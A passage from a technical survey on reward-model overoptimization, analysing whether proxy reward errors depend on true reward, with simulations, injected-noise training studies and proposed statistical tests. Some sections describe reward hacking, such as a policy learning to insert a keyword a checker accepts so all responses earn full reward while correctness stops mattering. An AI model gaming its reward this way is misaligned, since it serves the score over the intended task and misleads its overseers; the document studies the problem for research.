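| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

V and X each have the same distribution in all three columns. When only bad responses get the bonus, the correlation between X and V is just −0.14, yet best-of-256 almost always returns a bad response. The middle column is a necessary control because true reward also falls there between N = 4 and N = 64, so only the difference between columns measures the effect of dependence.

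With continuous rewards, the experimenter can use a copula to pair errors with gold rewards. For each response, the experimenter draws an error rank from the copula's distribution given the response's gold rank, then assigns the errors in order, with the largest going to the response with the highest drawn rank. Changing the copula's parameter changes the strength of the dependence but leaves the values of the errors and gold rewards the same. This method can therefore produce dependence of any chosen strength, unlike shuffling a real reward model's residuals. Changing the dependence also changes the variance of U, so the experimenter should compare pairings at equal N or equal KL divergence, not at equal β.

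### Why the error must stay fixed

A reward model that overrates a response by 3 points does so every time the policy produces that response. But noise that the experimenter redraws at every scoring mostly averages out, because reinforcement learning responds to a response's average score over many samples. If the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average over 10,000 scorings has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

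*On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that in REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, reward noise with mean zero that is independent of states and actions leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The noise only adds variance, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. At the KL-penalized optimum, the policy therefore multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(V/β) if the noise is redrawn, and to exp((V + X)/β) if the error is fixed, where V is the true reward, X is the error and β is the weight of the KL penalty.

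Noise that is redrawn each time a response is scored does not bias the gradient if its mean is zero at each response, even if its spread is wider on bad responses. A training experiment with such noise could easily make uneven spread look harmless, when the same spread in fixed errors would lower true reward. Best-of-N does not have this problem because it scores each candidate once, and a single fresh draw affects the selection exactly as a fixed error would.

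Several experiments on tasks with checkable answers add random errors to the reward and redraw them during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* injected mistakes into a clean reward, accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of correct ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped the results of unit tests on generated programs. In one condition each result flipped independently, and in another all the results for a group of programs flipped together or not at all. The experiment redrew the noise each time training returned to a prompt.

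If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, an answer's expected reward is

a + (1 − a − b)·V,

where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the rates above, this is 0.1 + 0.7V, so correct answers still earn more on average, but the difference is 30% smaller. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise finds that such noise weakens the learning signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that it slows learning but does not reverse its direction as long as the checker does better than chance, which means a + b < 1.

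These studies describe the noise as random, but errors in a yes-or-no reward cannot be independent of true reward, as explained earlier. Even after rescaling, the variance of the noise is 0.09 on wrong answers and 0.16 on correct ones. Training still works despite this dependence because the noise averages out, whereas a reward model's fixed errors would not.

### Errors that a policy can learn

Even if each response always gets the same error, training can exploit the errors only if the policy can learn where they are. An experimenter could compute each error from a hash of the response, which gives a random-looking number that is always the same for the same text. Adding a comma would then produce an unrelated error. A policy that writes long responses rarely produces the same text twice, so these errors would average out in training almost as if they were redrawn each time. Best-of-N sampling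 would still select responses with large positive errors. A real reward model tends to make similar errors on similar responses, so training can find and exploit them.

Gupta and Joshi draw the corresponding distinction for answer checkers. They call an error random if, once we know whether the answer is correct, nothing else about the prompt or response helps predict the error. Systematic errors depend on a feature of the response, such as a certain word or layout. A policy can learn through training to include or leave out such features, but it has nothing to learn from random errors.

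*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) injected random and systematic errors into the same training setup with two language models. Random flips delayed learning but led to similar final performance, as did systematic rejections of correct answers, such as rejecting every correct answer written in English. When the checker accepted any response containing a certain keyword, performance levelled off or collapsed, depending on the keyword. One likely reason is that a policy can add the keyword to every response, so that all responses get the full reward and correctness no longer affects training.

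*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) held total noise constant in experiments where the policy's own outputs determined the reward. Noise that depended on the policy did substantially more harm than noise that did not, and wrongly rewarding bad answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting good ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used other systematic errors, including a reward that checked only the response's format.

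None of these experiments isolates the effect of the error's dependence on true reward. The keyword error, for example, is easier to learn than a random flip, and it also affects only wrong answers, since correct answers already get the full reward. A cleaner experiment would use errors that are equally easy to learn but differ in their relation to V.

One way is to train the base policy to end every response with one of 16 code words, chosen at random, and to remove the word before gold scoring. In the independent condition, any response ending in one particular code word gets a fixed bonus. In the dependent condition, responses ending in either of two code words get the same bonus, but only if their gold reward is below the median for the prompt. In both conditions, 1 in 16 of the base policy's responses gets the bonus, so X and V each have the same distribution in both conditions.

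At the KL-penalized optimum, the independent bonus would not affect V. Always using the rewarded word would account for log 16 (about 2.8 nats) of the KL divergence, and the rest would come from improving V. In the dependent condition, a sufficiently large bonus would shift the policy toward below-median responses. The design follows from the definitions, and no published study appears to have used it.

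### Simulated errors under best-of-N

Gui and colleagues ran the largest set of simulations. Their main grid has 162 cells, combining three distributions of true reward, six correlations between U and V from 0.5 to 0.95, and nine kinds of error. Eight kinds of error are independent of V by construction, which accounts for 144 cells. In the other 18, the spread of the error is proportional to the size of V. A further 12 cells have normal errors whose spread rises or falls steadily with V.

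For each cell, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and computed the average V for N up to 512. They counted a decline only if the drop from the peak to N = 512 was larger than chance could explain. The table covers the cells in which V is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Error | Independent of V? | Cells | True reward up to N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 6 | Kept rising |
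| Double exponential | Yes | 6 | No clear decline |
| Student's t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | Yes | 24 | Rose, then fell in all 24 |
| Student's t, 10 or 30 degrees of freedom | Yes | 12 | No clear decline |
| Normal, spread proportional to the size of V | No | 6 | Kept rising |
| Normal, spread greatest at high V | No | 6 | Highest at N = 512 |
| Normal, spread greatest at low V | No | 6 | Rose, then fell in 4 |

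The independent errors behaved as the theorems predict. All the Student's t errors are heavy-tailed, so true reward must eventually return to its starting value, but with light enough tails this takes more than 512 candidates. With ν degrees of freedom and N candidates, the remaining gain in true reward eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν). At N = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30.

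A more accurate proxy delayed the decline without preventing it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30. The decline was also more common when V had only two values (28 of 54 cells) than when V was normal (17 cells), because a normal V has a tail that competes with the tail of the error.

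The last two rows of the table amount to the pairing comparison described above, although Gui and colleagues do not present them that way. The error's standard deviation is proportional to exp(V/√3) in one row and exp(−V/√3) in the other. Since V is symmetric around zero, the errors have the same overall distribution in both rows at any given correlation. The rows differ only in whether good or bad responses get the widest errors, so the different outcomes must come from the pairing.

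At a correlation of 0.5, with the widest errors on bad responses, true reward peaked at N = 4 and then dropped by 1.94. True reward cannot exceed 1.73, so it must have ended below −0.2, which is lower than the base policy's average of 0. Under best-of-N, independent errors cannot push true reward below that average, however heavy their tails.

At a correlation of 0.8, true reward peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.60, even though the proxy picked the better of two random responses 82.8% of the time. If U and V were jointly normal with the same correlation, this accuracy would be 79.5%, and selection would do no harm. A proxy can therefore rank typical pairs more accurately than a harmless one and still lead to lower true reward as N grows. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, true reward had not declined by N = 512, though Proposition 3.4 implies that it eventually must.

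These are strong forms of dependence, since the error's standard deviation is 7.4 times as large at the worst responses as at the best. Errors whose spread is proportional to the size of V are also dependent, but they caused no decline. In that case the best and worst responses have equally wide errors, and the best responses score highest because their true reward is higher.

### Changing the reward model's input

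Gui and colleagues also changed the errors of real reward models while keeping the answers fixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored each answer with and without the question. Every answer kept its gold label, so any difference between a model's two best-of-N curves came from the scores. The researchers did not set the relation between error and correctness themselves.

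Accuracy clearly declined as N grew in only one of the 16 combinations of task, reward model and input. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored competition answers without the question, its rank accuracy fell from 74% to 58%. Accuracy on the task peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64, then dropped by 6 percentage points by N = 256. Answers with the top 1% of scores were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average, compared with 5.4 points more often with the question included.

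Removing the question had also changed the chat template, the markup that identifies who wrote each part of a conversation. Tulu normally scores an answer in the assistant's position after a user's question, but in the answer-only condition the answer was in the user's position. When Gui and colleagues kept the normal template and replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, the decline was under 1 point and could have been chance. Pairing each answer with the wrong question gave a similar result. The missing question alone therefore does not explain the failure, and the template change may have caused much of it.

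The negative figure for the top 1% is evidence against independence in the answer-only condition, because selecting on U cannot lower average V when the error is independent. However, the checker looked for a boxed final answer, and the top-scoring responses were 2.6 points less likely to contain one, so some of the apparent failure could come from the checker rejecting unboxed answers.

### Heavy-tailed rewards in training

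*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* changed the proxy during reinforcement learning. The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model and used a larger reward model as gold. After standardizing the proxy scores, they replaced each score r with

sign(r)·|r|^κ, for κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10.

When κ = 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 2 becomes 256. The order of the responses stays the same, so best-of-N selects the same ones. The transformation matters for training because the size of the reward affects each update.

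With a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed when κ was above 1. With penalties based on Rényi divergence, which weigh large increases in a response's probability more heavily, gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. The experiment provides evidence about how tail weight and the choice of penalty interact, but its design does not ensure that the error is independent of gold reward. Researchers did not control the original reward model's error, and the transformation adds an error that depends on the original score, which reflects quality.

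A second construction in the same paper adds noise Z − E[Z] to the proxy, where Z follows a Weibull distribution, P(Z > z) = exp(−(z/η)^k), with k between 0.2 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean keeps the noise unbiased at every response. But the scale η is the estimated standard error of that response's reward, so the noise is independent of gold reward only if this standard error is too, which the construction does not ensure.

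The noise is also very skewed. At k = 0.2, its standard deviation is about 1,900 times η, and 93% of draws are negative. In a short training run, responses with a large η would therefore usually look worse than they are, even though the noise averages to zero. Gold reward stayed stable in the reported runs, but all of them used Rényi penalties. Without a KL run on the same noise, it is unclear whether the Rényi penalty kept gold reward stable.

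### Proxies reversed at the top

Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy whose error depends entirely on true reward. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the true reward, V. The proxy equalled V for most summaries, but among the best 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% it decreased as V increased. As N grew, the true reward of the summaries selected by best-of-N rose and then fell.

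Best-of-N can still select good responses after such a reversal. Suppose the best 5% of responses still get the highest 5% of proxy scores, but in reverse order. The response that best-of-N selects is then better than about 96.3% of responses on average at N = 50, and about 95.1% at N = 1,000. The decline stops near the 95th percentile because the response with the highest proxy score is the worst of the top 5%, which is still better than 95% of all responses. Khalaf and colleagues measured success as the chance of beating a random response's reward by at least 10%, so their curves do not directly show how good the selected summaries were.

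Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a smaller example with five possible outputs and two proxies, A and B. The example includes all the numbers needed to calculate the error.

| Base probability | V | U under A | X under A | U under B | X under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.90 |
| 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
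| 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | +0.52 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The base policy's average V is 0.31. With proxy A, which overrates two rare outputs, best-of-N raises V to 0.68 at N = 8, then lowers it toward 0.10 as N grows. The KL-penalized optimum reaches a V of 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at β = 0.05. With proxy B, which overrates the most common output, both methods lower V from the start.

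The correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy is 0.93 for A, so the later failure can't be predicted from it. For B the covariance is negative, which correctly predicts that even mild optimization will lower true reward.

Neither error is independent of V. When each output has a different true reward and a single fixed error, as here, the error can be independent of V only if it is constant. For a varying error to be independent, a small example needs several outputs at each level of V, with the same distribution of errors at every level.

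### Proxies trained on corrupted labels

Other experiments add noise to the preference data instead of the scores. Khalaf and colleagues labelled pairs of responses with a gold reward model, reversed either none of the labels or a random 25%, and trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs. They then used the proxies to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, gold reward rose and then fell.

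Random mistakes in the labels do not produce independent errors in the scores. Originally, the response with the higher gold reward was always labeled better. After 25% of the labels were reversed at random, it had a 75% chance of being labeled better, however close or far apart the two gold scores were. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, that corresponds to a score difference of 1.1 for every pair. No set of scores can satisfy this for three or more responses of different quality, so the trained scores can only approximate it. The resulting error is a fixed function of the text, and its relation to gold reward depends on what the network learned.

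Wen and colleagues used the same approach to build their 90 pairs of proxy and gold models. They chose which labels to reverse so that any two training sets disagreed on a share of labels equal to the difference between their reversal rates. For example, sets with 5% and 15% of labels reversed disagree on 10% of labels. This controls how much the models' training data differ, but not how their errors relate to gold reward.

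Swapping the proxy and gold models adds a further constraint. Suppose the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the gold reward and the error X is independent of V. After the swap, the error is −X, and its covariance with the new gold reward U is −Var(X). So if rewards are on a common scale and no errors are constant, the error can be independent of gold in at most 45 of the 90 pairs. If the experimenter fits a new slope in each direction, the error can be independent in both directions only when the two models' scores are jointly normal.

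Of the two gold models described earlier, the one whose reward barely fell had been trained on unreversed labels, and the one whose reward clearly fell had been trained with 15% of its labels reversed. The choice of gold model can therefore change the apparent relation between error and true reward, even within one family of models.

### Testing the tests

Data with known errors can also show how reliable a statistical test is. To measure the false alarm rate, the experimenter adds independent errors to a pool's gold rewards, runs the whole analysis, and repeats this with new errors perhaps 1,000 times. Each run should centre within prompts, fit the slope, and include any noise in the gold labels. If the true rate is 5%, 1,000 runs will usually give a measured rate between 3.6% and 6.4%.

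This would expose mistakes that are hard to see in a formula. In the earlier example of noisy gold, using the same label to sort the responses and to compute the residual produced a correlation of −0.26 between independent quantities. With 1,000 responses, an ordinary correlation test rejects independence when the correlation is beyond about ±0.06, so it would raise a false alarm almost every time. Running several tests also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to 23% for five independent tests at the 5% level.

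To measure power, the experimenter repeats the procedure with dependence of known size, such as errors that spread 10%, 20% or 50% more widely on bad responses. The share of rejections at each size shows how reliably the test detects it with that number of prompts and responses. A failure to reject independence is hard to interpret without these rates, because it is meaningful if the test would have caught a 20% difference nine times out of ten, but not if it would have caught it only one time in ten.

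Gui and colleagues' simulations partially check their method of detecting declines in this way. The method reported no decline in the 12 cells with uniform V and independent normal or double exponential errors, where theory rules one out. Theory predicts an eventual decline in the other 42 cells. The method detected one in 24 of the 36 with Student's t errors and in four of the six with the widest errors on bad responses. The declines it missed lie beyond N = 512. Gui and colleagues also tested a deliberately naive scorer that rewards verbosity on the public candidate pools. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the measure can detect a bad scorer outside the simulations.

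### What injected errors leave unknown

Injecting errors shows what a given kind of dependence would do, but not how much of it real reward models have. Gui and colleagues chose the sevenfold difference in spread in their simulations, and a smaller difference would have delayed the decline in true reward. Matching a simulation to a real best-of-N curve is not enough to measure the dependence, because independent heavy-tailed errors and dependent normal errors can both make true reward rise and then fall. The strength of the dependence has to be measured from a real reward model's residuals. An experimenter could then inject errors with the measured spread and tails to predict how far that reward model can be optimized before true reward falls.

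## Why direct tests are rare

An experimenter could use a real reward model's residuals to estimate how strongly its error depends on true reward, but hardly anyone seems to have tried. In December 2026, five searches of the research repository arXiv and one web search found no study that tests whether the two are independent. The queries covered independent error, residuals grouped by gold reward, copulas and tail dependence, and tests of the assumption behind the theorems of Kwa and colleagues. The copula query returned mostly finance papers. The searches could have missed a study that uses different terms, and AI companies may have run tests without publishing them.

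### The nearest published work

Researchers run formal tests on reward models and automated judges, but they test other hypotheses. *Reward Auditor* (2025) compares a reward model's confidence on the same examples before and after a change to the input, and tests whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) tests whether two models' failures are independent of each other. It estimates each task's difficulty from how often the other models fail it, then checks whether the two models fail together more often than their failure rates at that difficulty predict. Researchers in this field already know the statistical methods, so a lack of tools doesn't explain why direct tests are rare.

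Yano and colleagues came close to a direct test when they compared the proxy scores of correct and incorrect answers. If the error were independent of correctness, both groups of scores would have the same variance. With many answers in each group, the incorrect answers would have the larger sample variance about half the time. Instead, they had the larger variance in at least 71% of cases. This is evidence against independence, though Yano and colleagues were studying best-of-N and did not present it as a test. A checker that rejects some correct answers would also increase the variance of the scores of answers marked incorrect.

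Choi and colleagues compared forecasts with and without the covariance between error and gold reward, and found that including it mattered much more on some datasets than on others. On machine translations, mild optimization raised the gold rating by 0.85 on average. The forecast that assumed zero covariance was off by 0.62, and the one that used the measured covariance by 0.13. On short stories, where the average gain was 0.33, the two forecasts were off by only 0.021 and 0.016, respectively. As with their results on summaries, noise in the gold ratings could account for part of the difference.

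### An assumption chosen for tractability

Kwa and Thomas, whose theorems assume independence, explained why in the online discussion of their 2023 post. They wanted to study regressional Goodhart, the case in which the proxy is the true reward plus noise, which led them naturally to independent error. They also found it more interesting to show that optimization can fail even when the error is independent of true reward. To model harmful dependence, they would have had to choose a form for it, and they could not think of a simple one. They added that independence was easier to work with than more realistic assumptions, and that the proof was already hard enough.

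They did offer a rough justification. Some features of a plan make it better and also raise its rating. Others, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. If the two kinds of features vary independently, the error will be roughly independent of true reward.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise describe their setting as a "very basic model" and argue that optimization can go wrong even there. A result of this kind doesn't need a realistic assumption, but a theorem that guarantees good outcomes does, because the guarantee no longer applies if the error depends on true reward.

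The follow-up research these authors proposed was mostly theoretical. Kwa and colleagues suggest weakening the independence assumption and call for research into why responses with high error have low true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi continued the theoretical work. They recommend an empirical study of how common heavy-tailed proxies are, but write that in real settings we have access to neither the goal (V here) nor the discrepancy (X). Researchers who consider both quantities inaccessible are unlikely to propose measuring how they are related.

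### Testing a hypothesis that few people believe

Readers of the 2023 post objected to the assumption. One thought catastrophic Goodhart was much more likely to come from error that depends on true reward than from independent, heavy-tailed error. A proxy that tracks the goal in ordinary situations can stop tracking it in others. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifeless imitations of people. A capable expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one designed to manipulate them.

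Another objection was that U and V might be two separate functions that happen to agree on familiar cases. The error would then depend on V simply because we compute it by subtracting V. If U and V are unrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between U − V and V is −0.71. A useless proxy like this would still pass the residual test, because the fitted slope would be zero and the residual would be U itself, which is independent of V. Experimenters should therefore always report the slope along with the test.

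In the discussion of their paper, Gao and colleagues agreed that only some cases of gold plus noise are clearly distinct from other kinds of failure, and that the rest is "a bit blurry". One of the 2023 post's authors later called independence "pretty unrealistic", and wrote that the result of optimization would depend mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high error are.

A researcher gains little by rejecting a hypothesis that nearly everyone expects to be false. This probably discourages tests, but that explanation is an inference from the general agreement, since none of these researchers gives it as a reason.

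However, people agree only that some dependence exists. Its size and form are unknown, and they determine how optimization affects true reward. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the same overall distribution of errors was harmless when good responses had the widest errors, but pushed true reward below the base policy's average when bad responses had them. One participant in the forum discussions concluded that almost any prediction could be justified without independence, which is a good reason to measure the dependence.

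Rejecting independence would be of little use by itself, because a large enough sample can detect a trivial departure from it. With 51,000 independent responses in each fifth of gold reward, an experimenter could usually detect a 1.3% difference in the error's spread. In the earlier two-level example, a difference that small would start to lower true reward only at a KL divergence of nearly 800 nats. A useful test would estimate how the error changes with quality and give a confidence interval. Bound and Krueger's comparison of survey answers with tax records was useful because it showed the direction of the dependence.

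### The labelling budget

The cost of measuring true reward is a better-documented obstacle. Afrin and Shihab write that target quality is "rarely observed". Shang and colleagues say that ranking accuracy became the main measure of reward models largely because it needs only preference labels, not direct access to true reward. Preference labels only compare responses, so most of developers' existing human data is hard to sort into groups by quality.

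The table gives a budget for collecting suitable ratings. The experimenter gets two ratings per response, using one to sort the responses into ten quality groups and the other to compute the residual. As in the running example, the reward model's error has a variance of 0.5 and the noise in each rating has a variance of 0.25. The noise hides part of any difference in spread, so a 10% difference in the spread of the errors becomes a 7% difference in the spread of the residuals. The first three rows allow for similar errors on responses to the same prompt, which multiply the required number of ratings by 1.9. The last column assumes two minutes per rating, a figure chosen for illustration.

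| What the experimenter wants to detect | Responses | Ratings | Hours of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread 50% wider in one group than another | 1,600 | 3,200 | 110 |
| Errors spread 20% wider | 9,000 | 18,000 | 600 |
| Errors spread 10% wider | 35,000 | 70,000 | 2,300 |
| 30% more joint extremes than under independence | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 67,000 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. The first three rows don't account for how sorting by a noisy rating mixes quality levels, and the last row doesn't account for rating noise or similar errors within prompts.

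The ratings for the last row would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work, which easily explains why nobody has tested for joint extremes with human ratings. Workload doesn't explain the lack of simpler tests, though. One person could provide the ratings for the first row in about three weeks, and a 50% difference in spread is large enough to make even mild optimization harmful. An experimenter who uses a reward model as gold doesn't need human ratings at all.

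### Cheaper ways to find the same problems

A developer can also optimize against the proxy and then rate the results. With 400 responses from the base policy and 400 from the optimized one, the difference in average true reward has a standard error of about 0.07 standard deviations. This takes 800 ratings, a quarter of the smallest number of ratings in the table, and it tests whether optimization raised true reward, which is what matters most to the developer.

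Best-of-N makes this especially easy because it involves no training. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends it for experiments on overoptimization because it performs reliably and is simple to analyse mathematically. It can also give better results than reinforcement learning, as best-of-64 did for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web.

Ranking accuracy can be measured before optimization and partly predicts how well optimization will work. Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N performed against it, and 0.61 with how well PPO did. But policies optimized against equally accurate reward models could still perform quite differently. In the public candidate pools that Gui and colleagues analysed, accuracy was about as good as their tail statistic at predicting where limiting N would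 help.

Some methods reduce the effect of reward model errors without requiring anyone to study them. Gui and colleagues compared their limit on N with a softer form of best-of-N that doesn't always choose the top-ranked response. On average, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points over ordinary best-of-32 and the softer rule raised it by 0.68, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. For the six combinations of task and reward model with negative tail excess, both methods raised the share by about 9 points. A developer who mainly wants good outputs may therefore see little reason to study the errors. This too is an inference, but it fits what developers usually measure.

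### What a dependence test would add

Rating the optimized policy shows whether true reward fell, but not why. Wen and colleagues point out that such ratings cannot distinguish a fault in the reward model from a fault in the training process. They also cannot distinguish independent heavy-tailed errors from errors that depend on true reward, and the two may need different fixes.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A developer can bound the proxy by capping it, so that all scores above some level c count as c. As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy approaches sampling at random from the base policy's responses that score at least c. If the error is independent of true reward, these responses are on average at least as good as the base policy's responses overall, whatever the value of c.

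If the error depends on true reward, it matters where the cap is set. In the earlier example, half the responses are good, and the error's variance is 4 on bad responses and 1 on good ones. With a cap at 1, 62% of the optimized policy's responses are good, compared with 6% with a cap at 4 and 50% without optimization. A developer who had estimated the error's spread at each quality level would know to choose the lower cap.

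Such estimates could also provide a warning before optimization. Choi and colleagues describe a developer who has 300 responses with repeated ratings and uses them to forecast the gain from optimizing over 1,000 candidates that do not exist yet. However, they tested most of their forecasts only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and the rest up to 0.20 nats. Even best-of-2 sampling reaches about 0.19 nats.

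Real training may also fall short of the optimum that such a forecast assumes. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. One reward model chose the pairs, and another provided the gold reward. They estimated the gain in gold reward by reweighting a fixed set of responses according to the trained policy's probabilities. The estimated gain was 0.021, half the 0.042 that ideal optimization would have produced at the same KL divergence. An estimate of dependence from the base policy's responses would have the same problem.

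### What has become easier

For tasks with checkable answers, much of the data now exists. The public benchmark that Gui and colleagues used already labels each response as correct or incorrect. A researcher can test a new reward model by scoring these responses and comparing the residuals of the correct and incorrect ones, which takes computing time but no new labels.

Researchers have also built large pools of responses scored by a gold reward model. One, from Aouad and colleagues, contains about 1.05 million responses with both proxy and gold scores. If error were independent of gold reward, about 105 of them would be in both the top 1% of errors and the bottom 1% of gold rewards. Anyone with access to the scores could count the actual number without any human ratings. The count would show dependence only relative to the gold model, and the result might not generalize because the pool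 has only 128 prompts. Lack of interest is a more plausible explanation than cost for why direct tests on such pools are rare.

Direct tests are still difficult for open-ended tasks, such as writing essays or giving advice, because the gold reward is itself a judgement. Adding more automated judges gives limited help because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of ten judges on two sets of preference comparisons and found average correlations of 0.21 and 0.22. At 0.21, ten judges provide only as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If further judges had equally correlated errors, no number of judges would provide more information than about five independent ones.

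Afrin and Shihab consider their two-label method most credible when the labels come from different mechanisms, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge. Essays and advice have no exact answer to check against, so both labels have to be judgements, which may share errors.
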